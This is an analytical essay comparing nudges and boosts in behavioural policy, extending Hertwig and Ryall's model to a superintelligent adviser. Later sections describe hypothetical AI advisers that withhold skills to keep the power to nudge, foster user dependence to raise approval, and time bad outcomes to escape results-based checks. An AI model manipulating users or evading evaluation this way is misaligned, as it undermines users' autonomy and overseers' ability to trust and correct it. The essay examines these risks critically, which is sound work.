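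The list works better as a set of considerations to weigh than as strict rules, which would exclude almost every nudge because companies can build a harmful choice architecture in nearly any market. For pensions, differing savings goals are a reason not to give everybody the same default rate, but a course is also hard to justify when many employees have little interest in learning about pensions. Herzog and Hertwig accept that in some settings both approaches might work, or neither.

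The condition about hidden nudges may also matter less than it seems. *Emotion Beyond Bias* cites evidence that telling people about a nudge doesn't change how susceptible they are to it, but that they are more susceptible if they already wanted the option it favours. If that holds generally, nudges have the least power over people whose goals they don't fit, although a person with conflicting goals may well want both options.

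### What a superintelligence would change

A superintelligence might know each person's goals much better than a pension provider does. It could then set a different default for each employee, which would weaken the objections that goals are uncertain and differ between people. But one person's goals can also conflict with each other. For example, someone may want to save for old age and also help her daughter buy a flat now. Even if the superintelligence knew exactly how strongly she felt about each, it might still have no neutral way to decide for her.

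A superintelligence would also make teaching cheap enough to give everyone a patient private tutor, who could try a tenth explanation after nine had failed and use examples from the pupil's own life. That should make the condition on ability easier to meet, since many people who fail a standard course might manage with enough individual help. Motivation is harder. A superintelligence could make the lessons so enjoyable that people kept coming back, but steering them to attend in this way might itself be a nudge.

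Learning would still take people's time, while a default takes none. Suppose that a skill needs a half-hour refresher every two months, which seems reasonable given how much Steib and colleagues' students forgot in eight weeks. Keeping up 100 skills would then take 300 hours a year, or more than seven working weeks. Better teaching could cut that figure, but people would still have to choose a few skills and rely on help, habit or defaults for everything else.

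Superintelligence would make nudging more effective too. An average effect near zero can include some nudges that work well and others that fail or backfire, and a system that could predict which nudges would work for each person might do far better than the nudge units' 1.4 points. It would also matter less that boosts last. Human policymakers value lasting skills partly because they can't be with people at every decision, but a superintelligent adviser more or less could be. On effectiveness alone, a superintelligence might therefore have less reason to boost than a government has.

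Greater intelligence does less to satisfy the condition about benevolence than any other on Hertwig's list. Knowing what people want doesn't make an adviser care about it, and an adviser that doesn't care could do more damage the better its nudges work. This is the best reason on the list to prefer boosts from a superintelligence, but it only holds if the adviser can't do similar damage through what it teaches.

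### Who benefits, and who gets the blame

Because boosts take ability and effort, they might mostly help people who are already doing well. Herzog and Hertwig call this a serious risk, particularly for less educated or disadvantaged groups, but say it depends on the boost. For example, opening a car door with the far hand takes much less ability and effort than using a decision tree.

Some boosts have helped those who were behind. In one study, families used an app with bedtime stories about maths, and children whose parents were anxious about maths caught up with their classmates. Herzog and Hertwig also report that a short training in self-regulation at school reduced the gap between richer and poorer children in how many went on to higher education. Together with the case of the business owners in the Dominican Republic, these results suggest that simple boosts needn't widen inequality.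 But advocates of boosting picked out these successes, so they don't show what a typical boost would do.

Nudges can also have unequal effects, though these are less visible. Opting out of a default takes some attention and confidence, and the people with the least of either are the most likely to stay with it. They therefore gain the most from a default that suits them and are the ones harmed by one that doesn't. A superintelligence could reduce both kinds of inequality by giving slower learners more help and fitting defaults to each person, if everyone had access to it.

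Chater and Loewenstein object more broadly that behavioural policy has wrongly concentrated on individual measures, which try to change how people behave within a system, rather than systemic ones such as taxes, regulation and bans. Companies have encouraged this focus because an industry that can present obesity or debt as personal weakness is less likely to face regulation. The fossil fuel lobby, for example, promoted the idea of a personal carbon footprint. Credit card companies have pushed for financial literacy lessons in schools, which critics see as a way to avoid tighter rules on lending.

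The objection applies to both nudges and boosts. Hertwig, Michie and colleagues (2025) use it against nudging in *Moving from nudging to boosting*, because they think nudging lets governments avoid responsibility by treating social problems as failures of individual decision-making. But the credit card example is about teaching people skills, so it counts at least as much against boosting.

Herzog and Hertwig answer that competent citizens are a first line of defence while regulation, which is often slow and contested, catches up. They add that skills can make systemic measures work better, for example when more people understand a tax incentive for saving well enough to claim it. This is a good reply to the claim that boosts are useless, though its strength depends on how good the eventual regulation is. It doesn't address the political worry that a government which has paid for lessons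 will feel less pressure to regulate.

Skills also help only when circumstances let people use them. As Hertwig and colleagues observe, knowing that fresh air reduces infection doesn't help if the windows don't open. Reijula, Kuorikoski and colleagues (2024) argue in *Nudge, Boost, or Design?* that better individual decisions are sometimes neither necessary nor sufficient for a better collective result, and that new rules or social norms may do more. For instance, if every driver learns to find the fastest route, they may all end up on the same side street.

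A superintelligence that only boosted people would often run into these limits. It could teach everyone to read the small print on a loan, when a better law would make the small print harmless. It could also teach voters and legislators how to write that law, which would be slower than changing the lending system itself but would leave the decision with them. Changing the system directly might spare people much debt and effort, but it would use a kind of power that a policy of only boosting was meant to rule out.

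## Is a boost morally different from a nudge?

Advocates of boosting such as Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff defend it on moral grounds as well as for its effectiveness. They argue that boosts respect autonomy more than nudges do, where autonomy roughly means running one's own life by one's own judgement. If they are right, a superintelligence that only boosted people would have a moral advantage over one that nudged them, even if the nudges got better results.

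Their argument has four steps:

1. A boost works only if the person cooperates. Nobody learns to draw a frequency tree by accident.
2. People can't cooperate with something they can't see, so a boost has to be open about what it is and what it is for.
3. Someone who cooperates knowingly is using her own judgement.
4. An influence that works through a person's judgement respects her autonomy more than one that bypasses it, as some nudges do.

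Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff accept that many nudges are visible. Employees usually know about automatic enrolment in a pension, for example. But people can notice a default without noticing how it changes their behaviour, and an employee may not realise that she would have stayed out if that had been the default. They add that a policymaker can assume people who take up a boost really want it. A high enrolment rate under a default is much weaker evidence of what employees want.

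Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig concede that a boost still intervenes in people's deliberation to improve their decisions, which they count as a weak infringement of liberty. A boost can also help one person influence another. Parents who learn to tell bedtime stories about maths keep their own autonomy, but they get better at steering their children, who may lose some of theirs.

### What the designer has to know

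Another argument for boosts is that their proponents need to know less about the people they want to help. A nudge changes behaviour whether or not people understand or approve of it. *Boosts vs. Nudges from a Welfarist Perspective* (Grüne-Yanoff, 2018) argues that anyone who proposes a nudge must therefore show that people are making a mistake, that the nudge will leave them better off by their own standards, and that the way it works doesn't spoil the gain. Someone who proposes a boost doesn't have to show any of this, because a boost does nothing until people understand it and choose to use it.

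Grüne-Yanoff (2021), in *Boosts*, illustrates the difference with two people, Larry and Laura. Larry refuses to save more today, so a policymaker uses Save More Tomorrow to get him to commit next year's money instead. But Larry may expect a large inheritance or know that he will die young, in which case his refusal was not a mistake. He may have his own ways of controlling his spending, which the plan could disrupt. He may also grow suspicious and lose trust in public institutions. A policymaker who knows only how most people respond to the plan can't tell whether any of this is true of Larry.

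Laura has taken a course on turning relative risks into counts of people, and now has to choose between two drugs, both described in relative risks. She has already decided whether to attend the course and whether to accept the skill, and now she must decide whether to use it on these drugs. In each decision, she can use facts about her life that the course designer doesn't have. The designer only needs to know that the course is useful, wanted and harmless on average.

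Grüne-Yanoff admits that Laura might be wrong about what she needs. Her last decision, whether to use the skill, may also be less free than it looks, because people can't switch off every skill at will. Someone who can read can't look at a word in her own language and see only shapes. A patient who has learned to ask "twice what?" may never again hear "this doubles your risk" as she used to. That is hardly a reason not to teach her, but it makes her decision to attend the most important of the three. She makes that decision when she knows least about what she will learn.

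The argument from knowledge also weakens as the designer learns more. A superintelligence that knew Larry well could have much of the knowledge that Grüne-Yanoff says nudgers need, so the case for having it boost people instead would depend more on autonomy.

### Does cooperation guarantee openness?

Sims and Müller (2018) argue in *Nudge Versus Boost* that we cannot infer that a policy is permissible from the fact that it is a boost. In their view, any distinction between boosts and nudges that supported this inference would be circular.

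The problem with the autonomy argument is its second step, which holds that boosts have to be open. They may have to be open by definition. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff write that a boost's objective must be transparent to the person, and Herzog and Hertwig still quote that definition. But then a course with a hidden aim isn't a boost, so we have to check a course for hidden aims before we can call it one, and we can't use the label as a reason to believe the course is open.

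The other possible reason is that boosts need cooperation and cooperation requires openness. This is a factual claim, and Sims and Müller offer abstinence-only sex education as a counterexample. It teaches teenagers a simple rule, to have no sex before marriage, which they can apply in any situation. It does nothing unless they cooperate, so it seems to work just as a boost does. But it also instils a moral outlook, and a pupil can cooperate with every lesson without realising this.

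People can cooperate with an activity without knowing its purpose, so their willing participation doesn't guarantee that its designer has been open about the aim. In one harmless case, a child who loves her bedtime maths stories cooperates fully, with no idea that somebody designed them to stop her parents' anxiety about maths from holding her back.

Compulsion explains only part of the problem. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff acknowledge that putting a boost into a compulsory school curriculum would curtail pupils' autonomy, so a defender of boosting could blame the compulsion rather than the boost. But a voluntary evening course with the same lessons could instil the same outlook.

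A better reply is that the abstinence rule isn't much of a competence. Unlike a patient who can draw a frequency tree, a teenager who has learned only to abstain is no better at deciding for herself when to have sex, with whom or with what protection. But this reply gives up the original argument, because it makes the moral difference depend on whether the lesson leaves the pupil able to disagree with her teacher rather than on whether she cooperated. Some respectable boosts also do badly by that standard. The Dutch Reach, for example, seems harmless mainly because nearly everyone already wants to avoid hitting cyclists.

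### Examples that change sides

We could instead define boosts and nudges by standard examples, but Sims and Müller reply that these examples can be reclassified. Save More Tomorrow is a textbook nudge, but employees in the original trial chose to join it. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff's list of boosts includes training in precommitment, which means arranging now to limit what one can do later. An employee who discovers through the plan that committing early works for her may have learned this skill, so the plan could also count as a boost. Similarly, replacing percentages with counts of patients in a hospital leaflet is a standard boost, but it could count as a nudge because wording is part of choice architecture.

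Looking at how an intervention works doesn't reliably show whether it is a boost or a nudge either. Researchers on heuristics and biases explain the power of defaults by inertia. But Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig point out that researchers on simple heuristics instead explain it by people treating the default as a recommendation and learning from it. They think these different explanations keep nudging and boosting distinct even when both approaches recommend the same default. But one default could work through inertia on one employee and as advice on another, and their employer would struggle to tell which was which.

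Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, questions whether nudges bypass people's judgement at all. In his account, a nudge is a feature of a setting that enables someone to use a heuristic she was already disposed to use. Suppose a canteen puts fruit at the entrance, and a customer takes an apple because it is good enough and she doesn't want to inspect every dish. She is reasoning well, because this is a sensible way to choose lunch and she can keep walking if she really wants cake.

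This defence of nudging also worries Parmer, because if nudged people can reason well, a designer can rely on that reasoning to lead them to the designer's own ends. He considers this a form of manipulation because it uses one part of autonomy, the ability to guide oneself, to undermine other parts. He is writing about nudges, but the worry applies at least as much to boosts, which depend even more on people thinking for themselves. A superintelligence that could predict what a pupil would conclude by reasoning well would not need to bypass her reasoning to influence her choices.

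### What is left of the distinction

Sims and Müller favor judging policies case by case. Bovens (2025), in *The ethics of boost*, takes much the same view and suggests that academics invented labels like "nudge" and "boost" for marketing. Hertwig, Michie and colleagues (2025), in *A reply to Luc Bovens*, answer that labels help guide policymakers and indicate the assumptions about people behind a policy. Labels may be useful in these ways, but they don't make a policy permissible.

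The distinction still has some moral weight. Someone who is tired, busy or mistrustful can stop a boost by not paying attention, whereas a default takes effect unless she makes an effort to stop it. People who have learned a bad decision tool may also notice that it fails and complain, as Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig point out, while people who don't know about a nudge can't complain about it. Neither advantage is guaranteed, as abstinence-only education shows. Still, if all we know about an intervention is that it is a boost, we have some reason to expect it to respect people's autonomy.

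Judging case by case also takes a lot of work. A government might run a few dozen behavioural policies, and critics can examine each one. A superintelligent adviser could influence people in millions of conversations a day, and critics could examine only a sample of them. People would need general rules about kinds of influence, and labels like "boost" and "nudge" are useful for stating those rules. A rule like "prefer boosts unless there is a good reason not to" could be sensible even though some boosts are bad.

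The rule might work better if it referred directly to what makes boosts attractive. Banerjee argues in *It's time we put agency into behavioural public policy* that policymakers should make agency a primary objective, and defines it as people's ability to form intentions and act on them freely. A rule based on agency would count against the abstinence course whether or not the course was really a boost. But it is harder to measure agency than to check whether somebody taught a class.

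### When better understanding might cost lives

Even if a boost is open and voluntary, it may conflict with other things that matter. Bovens discusses a graphic about breast cancer screening that the statistician David Spiegelhalter has presented. It follows the boosters' advice, using counts of women instead of percentages. Out of 200 women, it shows the following:

| Outcome | Without screening | With screening |
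|---|---|---|
| Die of breast cancer | 4 | 3 |
| Receive treatment and survive | 8 | 12 |
| Have a harmless cancer and never find out | 3 | 0 |

So screening saves one woman's life, and three others are treated for a cancer that would never have threatened them. Of the 12 who survive after treatment, 11 would have survived without screening. A woman who has just finished treatment might well believe, probably wrongly, that the scan saved her.

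Britain's National Health Service declined to publish the graphic, but its leaflet states in words that screening saves one woman in 200 and leads to needless treatment for three in every 200. Across the country, that comes to about 1,300 lives saved and 4,000 women treated needlessly each year. Bovens wonders whether the health service worried that the graphic would put women off screening, though he offers no direct evidence. If one woman in ten stayed away because of the graphic, and those women were at average risk, about 130 more women would die each year and about 400 would avoid needless treatment.

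Bovens insists that health officials should tell the truth. But he thinks they can have two aims in presenting it, to help people understand as fully as possible and to save lives. When the two conflict, he suggests, we may want to "boost a bit less to save a few more lives".

Hertwig and colleagues reply that the graphic is incomplete because it leaves out false positives, the scans that wrongly flag healthy women. They are right that women should know about these. But false positives are another drawback of screening, so including them would probably deter more women, which makes Bovens's problem worse.

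Their other reply is stronger. Women differ in how they weigh a small chance of being saved against a larger chance of needless treatment. Hertwig and colleagues don't trust a medical industry with its own interests, or paternalists who overlook these differences, to weigh the two for them. Bovens himself accepts that an informed woman is entitled to refuse. Officials who withhold the clearest explanation to keep attendance up are relying on some women to attend who would refuse if they understood. On the other hand, some women who stay away will die, and officials who expected those deaths can't disregard them. I find the case for full explanation more persuasive here, because the harms and benefits fall mostly on the woman who decides. It would be weaker for a vaccine that also protects other people.

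A superintelligence would be much more precise in using a slightly weaker boost to influence a choice. It might be able to predict which explanation would lead a particular woman to attend, and tell her nothing further. Everything it told her could be true, but it would be choosing how much she understood based on what she would then do.

### A licence to nudge

Bovens also asks why a nudge that people have agreed to should be worse than a boost. He starts with self-nudging, which advocates of boosting count as a boost. If a person can improve his control over his life by nudging himself, Bovens sees no reason why he can't do the same by asking someone else to nudge him.

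Bovens's example is a trial, which Hertwig co-authored, of longer family meals as a way to get children to eat more fruit and vegetables. Bovens says that only the person who plans the meals gains a skill, while the children are nudged. If planning such meals counts as a competence, so might choosing a good planner. A man can ask his wife to serve dinner on smaller plates, or take a job with a company whose canteen makes healthy food easy to choose. In both cases he has autonomously given someone else permission to nudge him.

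Bovens then extends the idea to countries. Citizens who elect a government can authorise it to nudge them, much as they can authorise it to tax tobacco or require seatbelts. To protect citizens who voted against the nudges, he would require nudges to be transparent and easy to resist.

In their reply, Hertwig and colleagues say that they don't oppose seatbelt laws or tobacco taxes and that boosting is only one policy tool among several. They add that they want policy to encourage collective action because people have to fight for laws that restrict corporations. They don't directly address the idea of a licence, but their distrust of choice architects suggests they might answer that a licence's value depends on who holds it.

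The individual licence seems valid to me. The man with the small plates knows what his wife is doing and why, and he can fetch a bigger plate whenever he likes. She picks the plates to influence what he eats, but she isn't governing his choice, because he can easily contest it. The argument is weaker for a country than for a marriage. A voter chooses between a few parties every few years, and has usually never heard of the default in a pension regulation. An election may give a government the authority to set that default, but this is much weaker consent than asking one's wife for a smaller plate.

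### Could a superintelligence hold such a licence?

Suppose a woman wants a superintelligent adviser to nudge her into eating less sugar. In principle she could license it to do so, as the man licensed his wife. But her agreement has to be her own, and the adviser may be very good at getting people to agree. If it raised the idea on the evening she was most likely to say yes, the licence itself could result from an unlicensed nudge. It would help if she decided away from the adviser and talked it over with a friend or her doctor, although they may be getting advice from it too.

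She doesn't have to understand every method the superintelligence will use. Patients give valid consent to an anaesthetic without knowing much pharmacology. But they know what the operation is for, and other doctors could find out if the anaesthetist had done something else. There may be nobody who can check a superintelligence like this, so it would be safer to give it a narrow licence whose results she can judge for herself, such as whether she is eating less sugar. If she licensed it to give her "a better life", it would also have to decide what a better life was, and after ten years of its nudges she might agree with whatever it had decided.

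Bovens's requirement that nudges be easy to resist also becomes harder to apply. When thousands of employees face the same default, the ones who opt out are evidence that the others could have done so. A nudge designed for one person provides no such evidence, and the adviser may have picked it because the adviser predicted that she wouldn't resist. A fairer test is whether she would resist if her goals changed. If she stopped caring about how much sugar she ate and the nudge still kept her away from cake, it would not be easy to resist in any sense that protects her.

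### What it would take to revoke the licence

A licence that she can't withdraw would give the adviser lasting power over her, so she has to be able to revoke it in practice. The hardest part may be that an adviser with permission to influence her eating could also affect how she feels about the adviser, and so whether she wants to revoke the licence. One partial remedy is to have the licence expire every few months unless she renews it, so that the arrangement ends if she does nothing. She would also need to decide whether to renew it in a setting that the adviser hasn't arranged.

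Instant revocation would defeat the purpose of some licences. Ulysses told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore him when he begged to be let go, because he knew that the Sirens' song would change his mind. A woman gains little from her licence if she can cancel it at midnight with a cake in front of her. A one-day delay would solve this, provided that she chose it beforehand. But if she comes to believe that the adviser is harming her, even a day may be too long, so there should be a quicker way to stop the adviser altogether.

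She also has to be able to manage afterwards. Someone who has let an adviser run her finances for 20 years can tell it to stop, but may then have no idea how to pay her taxes or judge a loan. She would still have the right to revoke, but would probably never use it. To keep that right usable, she would have to maintain enough skill to manage without the adviser, or at least to switch to another one. So even someone who is happy for a superintelligence to nudge her has a reason to want some boosts.

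Some of the adviser's influence would outlast the licence, because she would still have the habits it had encouraged, the standing orders it had set up and perhaps the friends it had introduced her to. She couldn't undo all of that and might not want to, but to decide what to undo she would need a record of what the adviser did and why. The adviser would have to keep that record in terms she could follow, and somebody else would need to be able to check that it was accurate.

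All of this would be harder for a country. If a government licensed a superintelligence to nudge the whole population, citizens could revoke the licence only by voting, and their votes would be among the choices it could influence. Bovens's democratic justification assumes that voters can judge for themselves whoever is nudging them. They can do this fairly well with an elected government, because opposition parties and journalists have reasons to publicise its failures. They would be much less able to judge a superintelligence if it supplied most of what they knew about its record.

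## Would a ruler who can nudge ever choose to boost?

People need skills to keep control of an adviser that nudges them. The adviser may be the best teacher available, but it may also have a reason not to teach them. *Nudge Versus Boost: Agency Dynamics Under Libertarian Paternalism* (Hertwig and Ryall, 2020) uses a mathematical model of a policymaker who can remove a person's bias instantly, permanently and at no cost. She may still leave the bias in place because she may want to use it later.

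Real boosts take time and money, but treating them as free strengthens the result, since a policymaker who withholds a free boost would be even less willing to spend time or money on one.

### A diner and four policies

The running example is a man who chooses between a big lunch and a small one. Three things can vary, and each takes the value +1 or −1:

- x is what suits him. It is +1 if he has burned a lot of calories and needs the big meal, and −1 if the small one is better.
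- y is what the policymaker wants him to eat, again +1 for big and −1 for small.
- φ is the context, which both of them can see. It is +1 in an ordinary cafeteria and −1 in one that puts healthy food up front.

His action, a, is +1 for the big meal and −1 for the small one. His payoff is a × x, so he gets 1 for a meal that suits him and −1 for one that doesn't. Her payoff is a × y. She knows the context and the odds, but she can't see x.

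Her four policies are to do nothing, to nudge him toward −1, to nudge him toward +1, and to boost him. The nudge toward −1 makes him respond as he would in the healthy cafeteria, and the nudge toward +1 makes him respond as he would in the ordinary one. Boosting replaces his mistaken beliefs about the odds with correct ones and makes him immune to both nudges from then on.

The man leads a sedentary life, so the small meal suits him on 80 per cent of days. His choice of cafeteria matches his needs only 60 per cent of the time, but he is overconfident and believes it matches them 90 per cent of the time. His days divide up like this:

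| | Small meal suits him | Big meal suits him |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy cafeteria | 48% | 8% |
| Ordinary cafeteria | 32% | 12% |

Without intervention, he eats small meals in the healthy cafeteria and big ones in the ordinary cafeteria, and he is right on 48 + 12 = 60 per cent of days. But the small meal is usually the better choice even in the ordinary cafeteria. If the policymaker nudges him toward it every day, he is right on 80 per cent of days. Boosting him gives the same result, because he learns the true odds and always chooses the small meal himself.

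Proposition 1 generalises this. A boost always gives the person the highest share of right choices that any policy can achieve, and a higher share than he achieves alone. Hertwig and Ryall acknowledge that they built this result into the model by making boosts free and always effective. If the policymaker's goals are close enough to his and he responds to the context, nudges alone can do just as well. (The formal statement adds that the best nudge differs between the two contexts. The cafeteria is a counterexample, because the same nudge is best in both, but the main point survives.)

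Nudges can't help someone who ignores the context. Suppose the man wrongly believes he is very active on 80 per cent of days. He then eats big meals in both cafeterias and is right only 20 per cent of the time. Rearranging the food doesn't change this, but a boost makes him right 80 per cent of the time.

### When the policymaker wants something else

A policymaker doesn't have to care about the man to boost him. Proposition 2 covers a single meal and finds that boosting is among her best policies exactly when

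(2P(x = 1 | φ) − 1) × (2P(y = 1 | φ) − 1) > 0

Each bracket is positive if the big meal is the more likely value in that context, and negative if the small meal is. So the product is positive when the meal that probably suits the diner is also the one the policymaker probably wants. A policymaker who wanted small meals only to cut the canteen's costs would be as willing to boost our sedentary diner as one who worried about his heart.

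Nudging can harm the diner when his goals and the policymaker's differ. In another version, the diner's choice of cafeteria matches his needs 90 per cent of the time. He knows this, so he has no bias, and he is right on 90 per cent of days. Then spinach growers lobby the policymaker, and she now wants him to eat the small meal, which includes spinach, practically every day. She nudges him into it, and he is right only 80 per cent of the time. His average payoff falls from 0.8 to 0.6.

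The diner in the spinach example understands the odds perfectly, but the policymaker can still steer him. Elsewhere in the model, a boost both corrects a person's beliefs and makes him immune to nudges. The example suggests that these effects are separate, since someone can know exactly what he ought to eat and still take whatever is at eye level. If real boosts only corrected beliefs, a policymaker would have less reason to withhold them, but they would also protect people less.

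### Why she never boosts

Now suppose the policymaker faces this choice repeatedly. If she nudges today, she can still boost tomorrow, but if she boosts today, she can never nudge the chooser again. Suppose also that her goals match his in one context and conflict with them in the other. In both contexts, nudges work, and he would do something she doesn't want if she didn't intervene.

Under Proposition 3, the ruler never boosts. If she and the person choosing agree in the current context, a nudge and a boost lead to the same meal, so boosting gains her nothing that day and leaves her worse off on every later day when they disagree. If they already disagree, boosting leaves her worse off at once.

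The strength of her preference for one action in a context is the chance that she wants it minus the chance that she wants the other. If she wants small meals there 90 per cent of the time, the strength is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Multiplying this strength by how often the context arises gives g for the context where they agree and c for the one where they conflict. She gets an average of g + c per period if she always nudges, but g − c once she has boosted him, so boosting reduces what she gets by an average of 2c in every later period.

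However small c is, 2c is greater than zero, so a policymaker who agrees with the man on 999 days out of 1,000 still won't boost him. Being able to nudge him later is valuable to her even if she has no plan to exploit him, and Hertwig and Ryall call this option value.

The conclusion that even a tiny conflict prevents boosting depends on nudges, as well as boosts, being effortless. If we extend the published model so that each nudge takes the policymaker an amount k of effort, a boost would save her that effort in every period, and a patient policymaker would boost whenever k was greater than 2c. If she rarely disagreed with the man, the nuisance of rearranging the cafeteria every day might lead her to teach him. A superintelligence could probably nudge with almost no effort, so even rare conflicts could be enough to stop it from boosting.

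The result also assumes that a boost is permanent. If skills fade, as they did in Steib and colleagues' experiment, the policymaker regains some of her ability to nudge. She then loses less by boosting and may be more willing to do so, though the person also gains less.

### When a nudge fails

Nudges don't work everywhere, and Hertwig and Ryall next suppose that they fail in the context where the policymaker and the man agree. To get him to do what suits them both there, she has to boost him. But if she boosts him, she can no longer nudge him when they disagree, so she must weigh that loss against the gain.

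The policymaker's decision depends on her patience. The discount factor, δ, is how much a payoff of 1 in the next period is worth to her today, so a patient policymaker has a δ close to 1. According to Proposition 4, she boosts the first time the agreeing context arises if and only if δ ≤ g/c. This condition, numbered (13) in Hertwig and Ryall's paper, doesn't follow from the equations just before it.

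Let s be the strength of her preference in the agreeing context. That context has already arisen today, so today's payoff should count in full. If she doesn't boost, she gets −s today and an average of c − g in each later period, which is worth

−s + δ(c − g) ÷ (1 − δ)

If she boosts, every sign reverses:

s + δ(g − c) ÷ (1 − δ)

Boosting is at least as good when

δ ≤ s ÷ (s + c − g)

The published condition multiplies today's payoff by the frequency of the context, even though the context has already arisen. When δ is 1, the published and corrected conditions both reduce to g ≥ c. If c is greater than g, the corrected threshold is higher, so impatient policymakers are more willing to boost than Proposition 4 implies.

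Suppose the strength of her preference is 0.8 in both contexts. If they agree 60 per cent of the time, g is 0.48 and c is 0.32, and she boosts however patient she is. If they agree only 40 per cent of the time, g and c swap values. The corrected threshold is then about 0.83 and the published one about 0.67, so a policymaker with a δ of 0.75 would boost under the corrected threshold but not under the published one. A policymaker with a δ of 0.95 would not boost under either.

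A superintelligence that expected to operate for centuries might hardly discount the future, so δ = 1 is the natural case to consider. If it couldn't nudge people in situations where its goals matched theirs, it would boost them only when its average gain in those situations was at least as big as its average loss from conflicts. But the better it is at nudging, the fewer situations there will be where goals match and it can't nudge. If nudges never fail, Proposition 3 applies and it doesn't boost at all.

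### A patient who prefers natural remedies

In Hertwig and Ryall's medical example, the conflict is less sinister than lobbying by spinach growers. An elderly man has symptoms that could mean colon cancer or colitis, an inflammation of the bowel. Of patients with these symptoms, 5 per cent have cancer and the rest have colitis. A test identifies either disease correctly 90 per cent of the time. Because cancer is rare among these patients, only 32 per cent of those whose test indicates cancer have it.

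The man dislikes conventional medicine and wants it only if he has cancer. In the model, an untreated cancer and a needless treatment count as equally bad mistakes, though few patients would see them that way. On that assumption, natural remedies are his best choice whatever the test shows. But he ignores the base rate, chooses conventional treatment whenever the test indicates cancer, and is right 90 per cent of the time. A boost that taught him to use natural frequencies would raise that to 95 per cent.

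The policymaker favours conventional drugs for colitis because they often work, but opposes expensive cancer treatment for the elderly because it barely lengthens their lives. She and the man therefore agree, though only just, when the test points to cancer, and disagree when it points to colitis. If her nudges work in both cases, she uses them in both, and his treatment matches what he would want only 10 per cent of the time.

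Suppose instead that a man who fears he has cancer can't be talked out of treatment, so only a boost would get him to decline it. The ruler would boost only if δ were below 0.02 under the published condition, or below about 0.11 under the corrected one. Hertwig and Ryall consider only values of 0.5 and above, so she doesn't boost under either condition. She cares too little about the cases where she and the man agree, which arise only 14 per cent of the time.

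As they point out, she may sincerely believe that the man will thank her once he has tried the drugs. She is still not serving his interests as he defines them. A superintelligence that was certain it knew what was good for people could reason the same way, and withhold a skill because it expected them to misuse it.

### Patience, dismissal and honest mistakes

In this model, a ruler's impatience can protect citizens. Hertwig and Ryall note that a short horizon, which politicians are often criticised for, may make them more willing to boost, because their successors will have to deal with the more competent citizens.

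In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) finds that patience has a similar effect on an AI adviser whose reward is its user's approval. In each round, the adviser can give its most helpful answer or send a slightly less useful message that makes the user more reliant on it. Reliant users question its answers less and rate them more highly. In one example, the less useful message lowers approval by 0.1 in the current round, and the first such message raises it by about 0.01 in every later round. The adviser therefore sends it only if it is patient enough to give all later rounds together more than ten times the weight of the current one, which means a discount factor above about 0.91.

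Hertwig and Ryall's policymaker preserves an existing weakness, whereas Oberman's adviser creates one. Neither has to wish anyone harm. If reliance doesn't fade, the adviser builds it early and then returns to giving its best answers, so someone who observed the adviser only later would see nothing wrong.

The threat of dismissal might discipline a patient policymaker. In Hertwig and Ryall's model, the policymaker serves for three periods and gets a bonus at the end if the person she influences is satisfied with her, meaning that his score for her isn't negative. They assume that her goals usually conflict with his in both contexts and that her nudges always work. He can't see what she is doing, but he adds a point for each good outcome and subtracts one for each bad one. Once she boosts him, he understands that she meant well and gives her a point in every period.

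Suppose a nudge raises her payoff by 0.8 on average, a boost lowers it by 0.8, a nudged person still gets a good outcome by luck 20 per cent of the time, and she doesn't discount the future. She always nudges in the first period, because she can make up for one bad result later. If the first result is bad, she boosts in the second period only if the bonus is at least 3.6. If his total is zero going into the third period, she boosts if the bonus is at least 2. If his total is +2, her bonus is safe, and if it is −2, the bonus is already lost, so she nudges in both cases.

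The possibility of dismissal can lead the ruler to boost, but only when she is in some danger of being dismissed and can still prevent it. While the person she influences is lucky, she keeps nudging him against his interests.

A superintelligence might be able to collect the bonus without luck and without ever boosting the person it advises. If it could tell which action would turn out well for him, it could nudge him into good outcomes in two periods and use the third for its own ends. People who judge an adviser only by results would have trouble catching this, because the superintelligence could choose when the bad results occur.

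In another extension, the policymaker shares the person's goals but has biases of her own. If they have the same bias, she sees nothing wrong with his decisions and does nothing. More generally, Hertwig and Ryall show that for every harmful nudge produced by conflicting goals, some mistaken belief would lead a well-meaning policymaker to the same nudge. A superintelligence is unlikely to neglect base rates, but it could be wrong about what makes a person's life go well, and then it might treat him exactly as a superintelligence with different goals would.

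### What a perfectly loyal adviser would do

Hertwig and Ryall don't apply their model to AI, so what follows extends it. Suppose a superintelligence wants almost exactly what the diner wants. If it can see no more than the human policymaker could, it can nudge him or boost him, and he will choose correctly 80 per cent of the time either way. In the model he has preferences about meals but not about policies, so he has no reason to care which it does. When the superintelligence is this loyal, the case for boosting him has to rest on something other than his meals.

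One reason to boost may be that he values running his own life, which the model leaves out. Another is that a boost would protect him if the adviser's goals turned against him. The adviser could then nudge him into a big meal every day, and he would be right only 20 per cent of the time. If it had already boosted him, he would stay at 80 per cent. With a 5 per cent chance of such a change, nudging gives him an expected score of 77 per cent, so the boost is worth three percentage points. That is a small gain for lunch, but it could matter a great deal for decisions that people can't reverse.

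An adviser that boosted the man early would also give up its power to exploit him later. A loyal adviser should be glad to do this, but by Proposition 3, one that expects even occasional conflict should not. A refusal to teach could therefore be a warning sign, though an imperfect one, since a loyal adviser might also refuse because the lesson wasn't worth the man's time.

### When the adviser can see what the person can't

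The human policymaker could do no better than 80 per cent because she couldn't see x. A superintelligence with access to the man's watch and medical records might know how much he had burned each day. It could then nudge him toward the small meal on days when that suited him and toward the big one on other days, and he would be right 100 per cent of the time. If he had been boosted instead, he would know only the odds and be immune to nudges, so he would stay at 80 per cent.

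This reverses the ranking in Proposition 1. If the man is boosted, he now chooses the wrong lunch one day in five, and a wrong medical decision could kill him. This is probably the best argument in the model for letting a superintelligence nudge. But it assumes that the adviser uses its knowledge to help him. An adviser with the same knowledge and opposite goals could make him choose wrong every day.

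The adviser could also tell him x. If he believes it, he is right 100 per cent of the time and makes the choice himself, but he will have to ask again tomorrow. He is like a patient who can read a finished frequency tree but can't draw one.

Telling and boosting work well together. If the adviser goes silent, a man who relied on it without learning the odds falls back to 60 per cent, while one who has learned them falls back only to 80. The second man can also roughly check what he hears. He knows he needs a big meal on about one day in five, so he should get suspicious if the adviser recommends one every other day.

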